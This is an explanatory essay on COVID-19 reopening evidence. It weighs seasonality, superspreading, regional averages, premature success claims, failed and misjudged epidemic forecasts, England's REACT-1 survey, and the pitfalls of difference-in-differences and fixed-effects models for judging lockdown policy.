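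Using American case counts up to March 2023, Rubin, Bushman and colleagues (2026) found in *Seasonal forcing and waning immunity drive the sub-annual periodicity* that the yearly cycle was stronger where winters were cold. Warm states such as Florida had two waves of similar size each year. This pattern is hard to explain without some seasonal effect, but in their model season produced several waves a year only when immunity also faded quickly. An analyst can therefore reasonably assume that season lowered R in Europe in spring 2020, but cannot say precisely by how much.

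### Countries the virus reached later

Travellers carried the virus across Europe from ski resorts such as Ischgl in Austria, and carnival celebrations and football matches helped it spread. Plümper and Neumayer (2020), in *Lockdown policies and the dynamics of the first wave*, measured how quickly known cases then grew. Italy went from 10 cases to 1,000 in eight days at the end of February, while Bulgaria took more than forty days and reached 1,000 only in late April. Countries that reached 10 cases a day later took, on average, 1.44 days longer to get from 10 to 1,000.

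Countries reached later may have had an advantage because governments were expecting the virus, people had seen pictures of Italian hospitals and were already keeping their distance, and laboratories could test more. Testing also exaggerates the contrast between Italy and these countries. Italy's known cases rose from 10 to 1,000 in about eight days, which is 6.6 doublings, or one every 1.2 days. Deaths in European countries initially doubled about every 2.5 days, according to *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe* (Dye, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). Italian laboratories were probably discovering an epidemic that had been growing unnoticed for weeks, rather than one that was spreading twice as fast as elsewhere.

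Plümper and Neumayer also classified lockdowns by the number of known infections per head when they began, and concluded that acting early in the epidemic mattered more than acting strictly. Norway, which closed schools and bars and quarantined travellers but never ordered people to stay at home, did particularly well. But it is hard to credit this to government speed, because a low case count on the day of a lockdown can mean that the government acted fast or that the virus had only just arrived. Plümper and Neumayer class the Czech lockdown as early and the Austrian one as later, though by their own dates Austria's order came only one day after the Czech one. At the peak, Austria had three times as many known infections per head, with only 50 per cent more tests. At a doubling time of 2.5 days, a one-day delay accounts for only about a third more infections.

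### Shorter epidemics, not flatter ones

In spring 2020, governments often said that restrictions would "flatten the curve", meaning slower growth towards a lower and later peak. Dye and colleagues tested whether countries with fewer deaths had flatter curves. They fitted the same flexible curve to weekly deaths in 24 countries, mostly in Europe, to estimate separately how fast deaths grew, how long they grew and how fast they declined.

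In countries with low death totals, deaths had grown for a shorter time, but they had not generally grown more slowly, nor had they fallen faster. These countries also had smaller populations and had locked down earlier in their epidemics. The table gives growth figures for six of the countries, with growth rates converted into doubling times.

| Country | Initial doubling time of deaths (days) | Days from first death to peak |
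|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1.7 | 21 |
| Denmark | 2.1 | 28 |
| United Kingdom | 2.0 | 42 |
| Italy | 2.4 | 45 |
| Sweden | 2.9 | 49 |
| Germany | 3.5 | 52 |

Denmark's deaths initially grew faster than Sweden's but peaked three weeks sooner. Germany is an exception to the general finding. Its deaths grew more slowly than Italy's and for slightly longer, so a flatter curve does describe the difference between those two countries.

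In a second analysis, of 30 countries, two numbers accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in total deaths (on a logarithmic scale):

total deaths ∝ population^0.49 × (deaths reported by the day of lockdown)^0.67

A country with twice as many deaths on the day of lockdown therefore ended up with about 1.6 times as many. Lockdowns began an average of nine days after the first death, enough time for deaths to grow about tenfold. Dye and colleagues take this as evidence that delay increased deaths, which is plausible given a doubling time of two or three days. But the formula cannot distinguish a government that acted slowly from an epidemic that was already large when officials noticed it. Deaths on the day of lockdown came mostly from infections about three weeks earlier, before most European governments had considered closing anything.

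The link with population is harder to explain, since a lockdown should work equally well in a large country. One suggested explanation is that infected travellers brought the virus into small countries fewer times. The number of introductions has much the same effect as the date of arrival. An epidemic that starts with ten chains of infection instead of one has ten times as many cases on any given day, which equals a head start of about eight days if cases double every 2.5 days. Another suggestion is that fewer people in small countries were exposed or susceptible, and the data do not show which explanation is right.

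A late start could also make a country look successful temporarily. Bulgaria, Poland, Romania and several of their neighbours had little or no excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected without a pandemic, up to the end of May 2020. Between June and mid-September, their excess mortality was 5 to 13 per cent, according to *Lessons learned and lessons missed*. A ranking of national policies in May would have placed these countries near the top.

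### How often an introduced case dies out

R is an average. When it is 2.5, most infected people infect nobody, and a few infect many, for instance at a party or in a choir. Epidemiologists call this unevenness overdispersion and describe it with a number, k, which is lower when infections are more concentrated. Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, estimated k at about 0.1, with a range of 0.05 to 0.2 if R is 2.5. At a k of 0.1, about 10 per cent of infected people cause 80 per cent of infections.

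Endo and colleagues inferred this from how unevenly the virus had taken hold by 27 February 2020. The United States had recorded 56 imported cases but only 2 known local infections, and Britain had recorded 12 imported cases and 1 local infection. Italy had recorded 3 imported cases and 121 local ones. Many countries were then testing mainly travellers, which would hide local infections and exaggerate the contrast. The team simulated several kinds of underreporting and found that it was unlikely to have made their estimate of k too low. Other estimates are higher, including 0.32 and 0.41 for two outbreaks in New Zealand (*A Bayesian modelling framework with model comparison for epidemics with super-spreading*). Of 27 estimates for whole study populations in *Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19*, 22 were below 1, so the exact value is uncertain, but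 there is little doubt that transmission is strongly concentrated.

The chance that an introduced case leads to no lasting outbreak follows from R and k. A chain of infection dies out if every person whom the first case infects starts a chain that also dies out. If q is the probability of this, then

q = (1 + R × (1 − q) ÷ k)^(−k)

Solving for q gives these probabilities:

| | R = 1.2 | R = 2.5 |
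|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally infectious | 69% | 11% |
| k = 0.4 | 90% | 61% |
| k = 0.1 | 97% | 86% |

With an R of 2.5 and a k of 0.1, six out of seven introductions die out without any intervention. If ten infected travellers arrive separately, the chance that all ten chains die out is still 22 per cent. If two identical regions each receive ten such travellers, there is about a one in three chance that one has an epidemic and the other escapes. A journalist comparing the regions afterwards could easily mistake this chance difference for an effect of policy or culture.

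Chance can also hide the effect of a reopening. Suppose a small country has ten infected people left when it reopens and R rises to 1.2. With a k of 0.1, the virus still has a 72 per cent chance of dying out. With 100 infected people, that chance is 4 per cent. An island that reopens after nearly eliminating the virus therefore offers little evidence about what the same step would do in Germany or Italy.

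Policy can affect how much chance matters, since a ban on large events removes some of the settings where one person can infect dozens. *Estimating Re and overdispersion in secondary cases* (Hodcroft, Wohlfender and colleagues, 2025) used virus sequences collected in 2021 and estimated a higher k for Denmark than for Switzerland or Germany, which suggests that superspreading played a smaller part in Denmark.

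### What Italy's average hides

Lombardy's death rate in early April 2020 was seven times Veneto's (8.26 against 1.17 per 10,000 inhabitants), although both regions were under the same national lockdown. Chance may have contributed to this gap, along with Lombardy's larger initial outbreak and Veneto's wider testing.

Lombardy has about a sixth of Italy's population. If the rest of the country had matched Veneto, the national figure would have been 2.35 deaths per 10,000, a rate found in neither region. Comparing that average with Germany's would hide the difference between a catastrophe in Lombardy and a much milder epidemic elsewhere in Italy.

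The national average also distorts the timing of the lockdown. Plümper and Neumayer calculate that Italy had about 12 known infections per 100,000 people when it closed Lombardy on 8 March, fewer than Spain (21) or Belgium (26) had when they locked down. By that measure, Italy acted early. But if half of those infections were in Lombardy, for example, the region's own rate was 36, and it closed later in its epidemic than Belgium did. The national order two days later came very early for regions with hardly any cases.

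*Institutions and the uneven geography of the first wave* reports that deaths in Lombardy were below the average of previous years for the first seven weeks of 2020, then rose steeply, with most of the excess between weeks 11 and 15. Deaths follow infection by about three weeks, so the earliest of these deaths came from infections in February, when the government had closed at most a few towns. Madrid's excess deaths were also concentrated in a few weeks. Comparing Lombardy with Madrid, or a lightly affected Italian region with a German state, removes more of the difference in initial outbreak size than comparing Italy with Germany.

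Regional figures also matter for judging a reopening. A country might have one region with 1,000 new infections per generation and an R of 0.8, while its other regions together have 50 and an R of 1.3. After twenty days the national total would have fallen from 1,050 to 553, and the reopening would look like a success. After another twenty days the total would have risen to 576, with 408 of those infections in the other regions.

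## What was claimed in the first weeks after reopening, and what followed

Within weeks of the first reopenings, banks, politicians and scientists drew firm conclusions from national epidemic curves. Some said that reopening was safe or that their country's approach had worked, while others forecast many thousands of deaths. By the end of 2020, enough had happened to check most of these claims.

### JP Morgan on the American states

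Around 20 May 2020, Marko Kolanovic and Bram Kaplan, two researchers at the investment bank JP Morgan, sent clients a note about the American states that had reopened. They compared each state's R on the day its lockdown ended with the latest estimate and wrote that "virtually everywhere, infection rates have declined after reopening". They also concluded that neither starting lockdowns nor ending them had changed the course of the pandemic. The Irish Times' *Reopening economy does not cause coronavirus spike* reported the note and suggested that Irish ministers should pay attention to it.

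The note allowed seven days for testing delays, according to *JP Morgan Research Shows Covid-19 Rate of Infection Declining in States* (2020), a report on the cryptocurrency site The Daily Hodl, which relied on a television presenter's summary. Seven days is probably too short. If the delay was 12 days, as in Germany, the counts of 20 May covered infections up to about 8 May, but an analyst who allowed seven days would date the latest ones to 13 May. A state that reopened on 9 May would then seem to have several days of good results after reopening, although all the infections counted occurred before it. Georgia, which reopened in the last week of April, had less than two weeks of usable data.

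A longer allowance would still have left the conclusion unsupported, because the note had no estimate of what R would have been without reopening. Suppose that in one state, growing caution and better contact tracing would have lowered R from 1.1 to 0.9, but reopening made it a tenth higher, at 0.99. R would still have declined after reopening, as the note reported, but four generations later the state would have 46 per cent more new infections than it would have had without reopening.

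Infections can also keep rising while R falls, if R stays above 1. *Potential US COVID-19 resurgence modelled as lockdowns ease* (Imperial College London, 2020), published at about the same time, estimated that R was still above 1 in 24 states, and that the whole uncertainty range for R lay below 1 in only about 16 per cent of states. Both sets of figures could have been right, because a state whose R fell from 1.3 to 1.1 would count as a success in JP Morgan's comparison and as an uncontrolled epidemic in Imperial's.

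New cases in the United States rose from about 20,000 a day at the end of May to more than 60,000 a day in the second half of July. Florida, Texas, Arizona and Georgia, which had all reopened fairly early, had large waves. So did California, although it was the first state to issue a stay-at-home order and reopened more slowly. The summer wave shows that the reopened states were not out of danger, but it does not establish how much of the rise came from reopening.

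### Governments that claimed success

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, made a similar argument on 20 May, telling reporters that people had predicted for weeks that Florida would be the next New York or Italy, and that this had not happened. That was true, but most of Florida had begun to reopen only on 4 May. Because infections are reported with a delay, the case count included only about four days of infections from after that date. The state was then reporting fewer than 1,000 new cases a day, and on 12 July it reported more than 15,000. Wider testing explains part of that increase, but not the rise in total deaths from about 2,000 to about 11,000 by the end of August. Florida still had far fewer deaths per head than New York at that point, so DeSantis's comparison with New York remained correct all summer.

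Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, ended the state of emergency on 25 May and credited the "Japan model" with almost bringing the epidemic under control in about six weeks. The government had relied on requests instead of orders, traced clusters of cases and advised people to avoid crowded, badly ventilated places. New cases had fallen to a few dozen a day, but they rose to about 1,600 a day in early August and almost 8,000 in January 2021, when the government declared a second emergency.

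In Argentina, President Alberto Fernández used foreign figures to defend a strict lockdown. At a press conference on 8 May, when Argentina had about 300 deaths, he said it would have had almost 14,000 if it had followed Sweden's example. He had scaled up Sweden's deaths to Argentina's population, which assumes that Argentina would have had the same death rate as Sweden under the same policy. This comparison was as premature as the claims people made for reopening, because the virus had reached Argentina later and winter was still to come there. Argentina passed 14,000 deaths in late September, although Buenos Aires had spent most of the months since May under restrictions. In October, Argentina's recorded deaths per head overtook Sweden's.

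Czechia closed early and required people to wear masks in public from March. At the end of June, Prague residents celebrated the end of the epidemic with a dinner for about 2,000 guests on Charles Bridge. Around the end of August, Prime Minister Andrej Babiš told a conference in Slovenia that his country was the best at dealing with COVID-19. By late October, Czechia had one of the highest infection rates in the world, and the government had closed schools and most shops again.

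Foreign newspapers praised Italy during the summer for its recovery from a disastrous spring. On 13 November, Italy reported 40,896 new cases, six times its spring peak of 6,554. This ratio greatly exaggerates the difference between the waves, because Italy had missed most infections in March. Daily deaths peaked at almost the same level in both, at 969 on 27 March and 993 on 3 December. Germany, which commentators had most often held up as a model, closed its restaurants again on 2 November and its schools and most shops on 16 December.

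The table gives rounded death totals for these places, as the authorities counted them at the time. The figures for Italy and Germany are from a date in the summer when both countries had a good reputation.

| Place | Date | Deaths by that date | Deaths by end of 2020 | Per 100,000 inhabitants, end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 8 May | 300 | 43,000 | 95 |
| Florida | 20 May | 2,000 | 22,000 | 100 |
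| Japan | 25 May | 850 | 3,500 | 3 |
| Italy | 31 July | 35,000 | 74,000 | 120 |
| Germany | 31 August | 9,000 | 33,000 | 40 |
| Czechia | 31 August | 400 | 12,000 | 110 |

In every row, most of the year's deaths came after the claim or the praise, though the majority was smaller in Italy. The size of the reversal varied widely. Abe was wrong to suggest that the epidemic was nearly over, but Japan still had one of the lowest death rates of any large country. Germany no longer had the very small epidemic it had in the spring, but its deaths per head were still about a third of Czechia's. Czechia went from one of Europe's best records to one of its worst in about three months.

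The autumn waves do not prove that the May reopenings were mistakes. In the five or six months between them, people came back from summer holidays, schools reopened and the weather turned colder. On the central estimate for Europe, the change of season alone would raise an R of 1.1 in May to 1.43 in November.

### Imperial College's scenarios for Italy

The best-known forecast of a disaster after reopening, Imperial College's Report 20, came out on 4 May, the day Italy restarted its factories and opened its parks. In the report, *Using mobility to estimate the transmission intensity of COVID-19 in Italy*, Vollmer, Mishra and colleagues (2020) combined Google's mobility data with the deaths reported in each region. In their model, R changes only when people's mobility changes, so a return to normal mobility would return R to its starting value, which they estimated at 3.4 on average.

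They simulated the eight weeks from 1 May with mobility staying at its lockdown level, returning 20 per cent of the way to normal, or returning 40 per cent of the way. For example, if people were making 70 per cent fewer visits to shops than usual, a 20 per cent return would leave visits 56 per cent below normal, and a 40 per cent return would leave them 42 per cent below. In the simulations, the smaller return led to 3,700 more deaths than unchanged mobility (uncertainty range 3,000 to 5,000), and the larger one led to 18,000 more (10,000 to 23,000). The results differed widely between the three regions below.

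| | Deaths by 1 May | Extra deaths, 20% return | Extra deaths, 40% return | Infected by 1 May | Infected after eight weeks, 40% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardy | 13,860 | 190 | 1,100 | 13% | 17% |
| Piedmont | 3,097 | 1,300 | 5,600 | 8% | 54% |
| Veneto | 1,479 | 930 | 4,100 | 4% | 44% |

The death totals understate how severe the 40 per cent scenario was, because many of the deaths from infections in those eight weeks would have come later. In Piedmont, about two million people would have caught the virus by the end of June. At the 1.3 per cent fatality rate that Vollmer and colleagues assumed for the region, about 26,000 of them would eventually have died, almost as many as had died in all of Italy by 1 May.

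#### What happened in Italy

Mobility rose by more than it did in the scenarios, though this took several weeks. By June, Italians had regained well over 40 per cent of their lost visits to shops and restaurants. Recorded deaths rose from 28,238 on 1 May to about 34,700 on 26 June, an increase of roughly 6,500 in eight weeks. This total includes everyone who would have died without any reopening, yet it is well below 10,000, the lower end of the forecast for extra deaths alone.

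Deaths also fell short of the smaller, 20 per cent scenario, whose lower end was 3,000. With a delay of about 21 days between infection and death, people infected after 4 May began to appear in the death count around 25 May, when it stood at about 32,900. About 1,800 more deaths followed by 26 June, which is below 3,000 even if the reopening caused all of them. Individual delays vary, so 1,800 is not an exact limit, but many of those deaths must have come from infections before 4 May.

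Vollmer and colleagues had said they assumed that people behaved as they had before the restrictions, apart from moving around less, and that they left out the effects of contact tracing, testing and isolating cases. Since Italy was about to expand these measures, they wrote that readers should treat the figures as "pessimistic projections". They also left out protective equipment and distancing on public transport, and noted that there would be considerably fewer extra deaths if mobility stayed low for longer before rising. However, they considered a 20 or 40 per cent return in mobility a conservative assumption, since it might well rise further.

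This defence holds for the simulation as a what-if exercise, because Italians did not go back to behaving as they had in February, and their experience cannot show what would have happened if they had. Their experience does refute the use of the model to forecast what would happen after 4 May. The link between movement and infection had changed, as it had in Germany, where mobility recovered in April while R stayed below 1. Masks, distancing, tracing and warmer weather probably all contributed, but their effects cannot be separated using the death figures.

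A reader identified another weakness on the day the report appeared, in a comment under *Imperial College report on Italy is now up*, a post on a statistics blog. In many regions the projected R was close to 1, so a small error could change whether the epidemic was forecast to grow or shrink. Over eight weeks, with a generation time of five days, infections fall by 44 per cent if R is 0.95 and rise by 73 per cent if it is 1.05. The reader suggested asking how far mobility could rise while R stayed safely below 1, instead of forecasting deaths. A later reply in the same discussion warned that if deaths kept falling after a reopening, politicians would be tempted to announce that the problem was solved.

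Imperial College applied the same 20 and 40 per cent scenarios to the United States later in May. It warned in its announcement that more movement could double the country's COVID-19 deaths within two months, but stressed that the figures were not projections. The country had 90,340 deaths on 19 May and 173,699 on 20 August (Georgia Emergency Management Agency's *Situation Report #154* (2020)), slightly less than double after three months. The scenario was therefore too severe for the United States as well, but a large resurgence did follow there within two months, while Italy had a quiet July.

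### One of 49 scenarios

Italy's government planned the reopening using secret forecasts from a team led by Stefano Merler at the Bruno Kessler Foundation in Trento. An extract leaked in April included a scenario in which 150,000 people would need intensive care. Italy had about 7,500 intensive care beds, or 12.5 per 100,000 people. By June a few hundred patients were in intensive care, and parts of the Italian press called the models a failure.

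Research Professional News' *Lead author of government-commissioned study says he regrets agreeing to secrecy* reports that other mathematicians defended the team. In an open letter of 10 June, Andrea Pugliese and Piermarco Cannarsa, the president of the Italian Mathematical Union, pointed out that the figure came from the worst of 49 scenarios. It assumed that everything, including schools, would reopen at once, but Italy reopened in stages and its pupils stayed at home until September. Because the government never tried that scenario, the low number of patients in June doesn't show whether the calculation was right.

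Merler said the government had not based its decisions on the extreme figures and that his team had deliberately erred on the side of caution. He regretted the secrecy and told the magazine he would not accept such terms again. Nobody outside the government could read the other 48 scenarios, so the public and other scientists could not tell how unusual the leaked one was.

The statistician Andrew Gelman described a similar mistake in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). A newspaper columnist had treated the upper limits of past forecasts by Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College, as predictions and said they were too high. An upper limit should nearly always be higher than the result, so a fair test is whether the result fell within the whole range. By that test, a forecast of 3,100 to 65,000 British deaths from swine flu in 2009 failed, because 457 people died.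 A forecast of 50 to 150,000 deaths from mad cow disease passed, with the number near the bottom of the range, but a range that wide could hardly have failed and gave the government very little information.

### Georgia and the forecast of 23,000 deaths

Those two older forecasts come from *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020), a critique of epidemic modelling. Its main example of a failed reopening forecast is Georgia. They write that a Massachusetts General Hospital model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of the state's reopening and that 896 people died, which would make the forecast about 26 times too high.

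On 24 April 2020, Massachusetts General Hospital warned that "lifting restrictions gradually over the next month can result in over 23,000 deaths" (*New Online COVID-19 Model Reveals How Lifting or Extending Different Social-Distancing Measures*). The month is the period in which Georgia would lift its restrictions, not the period in which the deaths would occur. A local television station, 11Alive, gave August as the end date for the deaths and quoted one of the modellers, Turgay Ayer, who expected a second wave two to three months after the lifting (*COVID-19 simulator sees a second wave of cases in Georgia*). According to Fox News, the online simulator ran to 31 August.

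Georgia had 5,092 deaths on 22 August (Medical Xpress, *Georgia becomes 10th state to top 5,000 virus deaths*, 2020) and 6,037 on 6 September (Darnell, *Georgia passes 6,000 coronavirus deaths*, 2020). If deaths rose at a steady rate between those dates, the total on 31 August was about 5,700, so the forecast was about four times too high. It was more accurate about timing, since infections peaked in July, within the two to three months that Ayer had given.

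The model also projected 1,940 deaths by the same date if Georgia kept its restrictions for another twelve weeks. The actual number was almost three times that, which put it between the two projections. The difference of 3,700 deaths is not a reliable estimate of the lives that longer restrictions would have saved, because a model that was wrong by a factor of four about one scenario could easily be wrong about the other.

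Jagpreet Chhatwal, who led the work, defended such models in the Harvard Medical School interview *Modeling COVID-19 as US restrictions lift, state by state*. He compared his projections to estimating the chance of rain or snow a month or two ahead, said that many could turn out wrong, and saw their main use in comparing what-if scenarios. The simulator's minimal-restrictions setting assumed that everyone returned to work and took no precautions beyond habits such as washing their hands and avoiding close contact when sick. Georgians were more careful than that. But the hospital had presented the figure as a possible result of the state's actual plan, and Georgia reopened sooner than the four weeks in the scenario, which should have meant more deaths. An error this large counts against the model even after allowing for the difference in behaviour.

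#### Judging forecasts before they end

Ioannidis and colleagues wrote their critique in June, two months before the Georgia forecast ended and just before the summer wave, so they judged the forecast too early. JP Morgan also judged the reopening too early.

On 10 June, Ashish Jha of the Harvard Global Health Institute said that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September, even if deaths stayed at 800 to 1,000 a day. Ioannidis and colleagues included this in their list of failed reopening forecasts because the daily average two weeks later was 601, though they promised to add the September total when it was known. The United States passed 200,000 deaths on 22 September.

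Other entries on the list are real failures. An internal government document from early May projected about 3,000 deaths a day by 1 June, but 731 were recorded that day. Counts are low on Mondays, and 1 June was a Monday, so the true level was somewhat higher, but still far below 3,000. The document also projected about 200,000 new cases a day by the end of May, and the country recorded 20,724.

The entry for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an economic model from the University of Pennsylvania, contains a different kind of error. The model had forecast 350,000 deaths by the end of June if states reopened, including 233,000 additional deaths due to reopening. By 23 June the total was about 116,000, and Ioannidis and colleagues entered the number of additional deaths as zero. The forecast total was far too high, but nobody can count the additional deaths, because nobody knows how many people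 would have died without reopening. The zero comes from subtracting the model's own estimate of that number, about 117,000, from the actual total, so it depends on the same model whose forecast was wrong.

Ioannidis himself had written on 9 April that the United States would probably have fewer than 40,000 deaths that season, as Gelman pointed out. Ioannidis and his co-authors acknowledge that his forecasts failed too. They deny that he predicted only 10,000 American deaths in a March article, saying that figure was one of two extreme scenarios meant to illustrate how little anyone knew. This defence is reasonable, and Merler's colleagues made the same one for the figure of 150,000 intensive care patients.

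They also object, fairly, that if modellers can always attribute the gap between forecast and outcome to restrictions or changed behaviour, no outcome can ever count against their forecasts. As a partial remedy, a commenter on Gelman's post proposed labelling each forecast as either conditional on no policy change or including the changes the forecaster expects. Readers could then check whether the condition was met before judging the forecast.

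### What usually happened when governments lifted measures

Individual claims and forecasts are weak evidence of what happened on average. Huisman and colleagues systematically compared weekly changes in the stringency index with changes in R in countries around the world, up to 3 May 2021. They measured the change in R in the same week and over the following one and two weeks. If the measures affected transmission, R should fall after governments tightened them and rise after governments relaxed them.

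In Europe, R tended to fall when governments tightened measures, and it fell further after larger changes. When governments relaxed measures, R showed no consistent pattern on any continent. Huisman and colleagues suggest that lifting a measure does not restore the earlier situation, because people remain more aware of the risk, and testing, tracing and quarantine continue. The number of infected people has also usually changed by the time a government lifts a measure. The researchers do not claim to have measured cause and effect, and they note that economic pressure, fatigue and the weather could have influenced the results.

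*Geographical Variation in SARS-CoV-2 Transmission Potential in Massachusetts* found a similar difference. R fell by about 15 per cent when the state closed schools and restricted gatherings in 2020, but it did not change by a statistically significant amount in any of the reopening phases, or after the state introduced a mask mandate or a curfew.

Reopening can have a real average effect even when the association is inconsistent, though JP Morgan's researchers might have seen these results as confirmation. If lifting a measure typically raised R by 0.05, while everything else that affects R moved it up or down by about 0.15 over the same weeks, R would still fall after more than a third of reopenings. The IMF study of 22 countries found a small average rise in cases after each reopening step.

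### England's random-sample survey

The best data on a reopening come from England in 2021. In the REACT-1 study, researchers invited randomly chosen people to send in a nose and throat swab, and tested between 98,000 and 168,000 of them in each of six rounds between January and July. Because they chose participants at random, the results did not depend on who felt ill or how many tests the health service ran. *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England’s roadmap out of lockdown* (Eales, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used these swabs to estimate R before and after each step of the reopening. It also estimated from the data that the delay between a change in the rules and a change in R was eight days.

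| Change | Date in 2021 | R afterwards | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | 6 January | 0.76 | 0.75–0.78 |
| Schools reopen | 8 March | 1.39 | 1.20–1.57 |
| Outdoor meetings of six people | 29 March | 0.39 | 0.28–0.57 |
| Shops and outdoor restaurants reopen | 12 April | 1.07 | 1.03–1.11 |
| Indoor restaurants reopen | 17 May | 1.28 | 1.24–1.30 |

The table shows R falling by 72 per cent, to about half its level under the full lockdown, after the rules changed on 29 March to let six people meet outdoors. Eales and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the Easter holidays, which began shortly afterwards and closed schools for two weeks and many workplaces for a long weekend. An analyst who did not know the school calendar would have found a very strong but misleading association between relaxing a rule and falling infection.

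The closures may not explain the whole swing in R. The model assumes that R changes abruptly after each step and stays constant until the next, so a brief rise or fall can largely determine the estimate for a whole period. An R of 1.39 for three weeks followed by 0.39 for sixteen days leaves about as many people infected as a constant R of 0.87, which is between the 0.76 during lockdown and the 1.07 after Easter. Eales and colleagues also suggest that some temporary influence may have inflated the estimate before Easter.

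The later steps are hard to interpret for other reasons. Vaccination was lowering R in these months, while the more infectious Delta variant was raising it. After adjusting for both, Eales and colleagues estimated that R rose by 49 per cent (range 2 to 75 per cent) when indoor restaurants reopened, compared with 20 per cent before the adjustment. The share of invited people who took part also fell, from 22.0 to 11.7 per cent, which could have introduced a bias that nobody can measure.

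The differences between age groups provide better evidence on schools. After the 8 March step, R rose 2.4-fold among people aged 18 to 34 but hardly at all among those aged 35 to 54, and infections among schoolchildren grew faster. A change in the weather or a general loss of caution would probably have affected all ages, whereas reopening schools and colleges would affect the young most. Random sampling avoided the problem of changes in the share of infections detected, but comparisons like this were still needed to separate the effects of schools, holidays and meetings.

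### Why a forecast can fail early but a model cannot succeed early

A forecast of 3,000 deaths a day by 1 June can be checked on that date. If the true number is about 1,000, the forecast is wrong, and we can tell without estimating the counterfactual. Data can rule out a larger forecast sooner than a smaller one, because a few hundred extra deaths could easily be due to chance or late reporting.

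The claim that a country's model works is harder to test, because it concerns both what would have happened under another policy and what will happen later. Two weeks after a reopening, the published case count will probably be falling whether R has stayed at 0.8 or jumped to 1.2, because most of the new infections are not yet in the count. A falling count is about equally likely in either case, so it gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. After two or three months, a lasting rise to 1.2 would be visible, so a count that is still low is good evidence that no such rise has occurred. It is not evidence that the policy was responsible, or that the same rules will be enough in November.

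When Italy's deaths stayed far below Imperial's scenarios, critics could fairly conclude that something in the model did not fit Italy in May and June, but not that reopening had no effect. Deaths might have fallen even faster under continued restrictions. Even without the predicted catastrophe, reopening could still have had a smaller effect, possibly amounting to hundreds of deaths.

#### Choosing the success stories

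People who looked for a country to copy in the summer of 2020 began with those that had done well and asked what they had in common. This method produces success stories even for a policy that does nothing. If twenty countries adopt such a policy and each has a one-in-four chance of a summer with few cases, about five will have one. A journalist who visits those five will find the policy in all of them. To learn anything about its effect, the journalist would also have to visit the other fifteen and the countries that never adopted it.

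Choosing the best performers also makes later disappointment likely. Suppose half of the variation in countries' spring results came from lasting differences, such as good health offices, and half from luck that would not carry over to autumn. On average, the countries at the top in spring would then keep only half of their lead over the rest. Part of the decline in Czechia or Germany would therefore have happened anyway, even if commentators could also find mistakes made over the summer.

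Critics who collect failed forecasts or premature celebrations are also choosing cases by their outcome. The list by Ioannidis and colleagues leaves out forecasts that were too low, except those that Ioannidis discusses as his own. Claims of victory become famous mainly when a large wave follows. On 8 June 2020, New Zealand's government announced that the country had no known active cases, and it lifted almost all domestic restrictions that night. An outbreak in Auckland in August led to a second lockdown there, but New Zealand had recorded only 25 deaths by the end of the year, and hardly anyone cites the announcement as premature.

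## Using another country to show what would have happened

Most early claims about reopening included no estimate of what would have happened under a different policy. Researchers who wanted one often based it on data from another place. If two countries are alike and only one locks down, the other shows roughly how the first would have fared without the lockdown. Economists have long studied taxes and labour laws this way. Epidemics are harder to compare because infections multiply, so small differences between two places can become large within weeks.

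### Difference-in-differences

The simplest design is difference-in-differences. The analyst subtracts the change in the place without the policy from the change in the place with it, and treats the remainder as the policy's effect. The two places may start at different levels, but the analyst must assume parallel trends, meaning that without the policy the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both.

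Exponential growth breaks this assumption even if the two epidemics differ only in size. Suppose cases double every five days in both places, starting from 100 in the first and 50 in the second. Ten days later they have 400 and 200, so the gap has grown from 50 to 200 with no difference in policy. If the first place had ordered a lockdown on day 0 that had no effect, an analyst would calculate (400 − 100) − (200 − 50) = 150 and conclude that the lockdown caused 150 extra cases. If the second place had ordered it instead, the analyst would conclude that it prevented 150 cases.

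Taking logarithms fixes the problem in this example because it turns equal ratios into equal differences. Cases quadrupled in both places, so the log of cases rose by ln 4 in both, and the estimated effect is zero.

They do not help when growth rates differ for reasons other than the policy. Suppose the first place has 400 cases and the second has 100. People in the first place see fewer others because the larger outbreak frightens them, so cases there double every ten days, while cases in the second double every five. If the first place also orders a lockdown that has no effect, it will have 800 cases after ten days and the second will have 400. An analyst comparing their growth would wrongly conclude that the lockdown cut cases by half.

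#### Many regions at once

With many regions and dates, researchers usually run a regression known as a two-way fixed effects model:

ln(cases) = level of the region + level of the date + b × (policy in force) + other influences

The region's level accounts for anything that keeps its cases a constant percentage above or below those elsewhere, and the date's level for anything that affects all regions on the same day. The remaining term, b, is supposed to be the effect of the policy.

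Gauthier (2021), in *On the Use of Two-Way Fixed Effects Models for Policy Evaluation*, shows that this equation does not fit the way epidemics grow. Its fixed level for each region can account only for a constant percentage difference in cases, but crowded housing, for example, makes the difference widen over time. If R is 1.5 in a crowded region and 1.25 in another, and both start with the same number of infections, the crowded region has three times as many after 30 days, and the ratio keeps growing.

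Researchers often test for parallel trends by checking whether the curves ran parallel before the policy, but this can mislead too. Gauthier simulated two regions, one with an infection rate 20 per cent higher than the other. Their curves looked parallel for the first 20 days and then moved far apart, even though the policy introduced on day 20 had no effect.

In a larger simulation, 100 regions adopted a policy on random dates, and the authorities detected every infection. Even under these ideal conditions, the standard regression showed a statistically significant increase in infections of about 8 per cent from a policy that had no effect. Estimating a separate effect for each day since the policy began worked better for the first day, but still gave badly wrong totals for what would have happened without the policy. Some of this error arises because Gauthier's simulated epidemics run until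 immunity slows them. Few Europeans were immune in spring 2020, so this problem was smaller then, but growing caution slows epidemics in much the same way.

Staggered lockdown dates add a further problem, which Gauthier takes from work by the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon and others. Suppose region A locks down in week 1 and region B in week 3. From week 3 on, the regression partly uses A as the comparison for B. If A's cases are still falling because of its own lockdown, and B's begin to fall at the same rate, B's lockdown appears to have had no effect.

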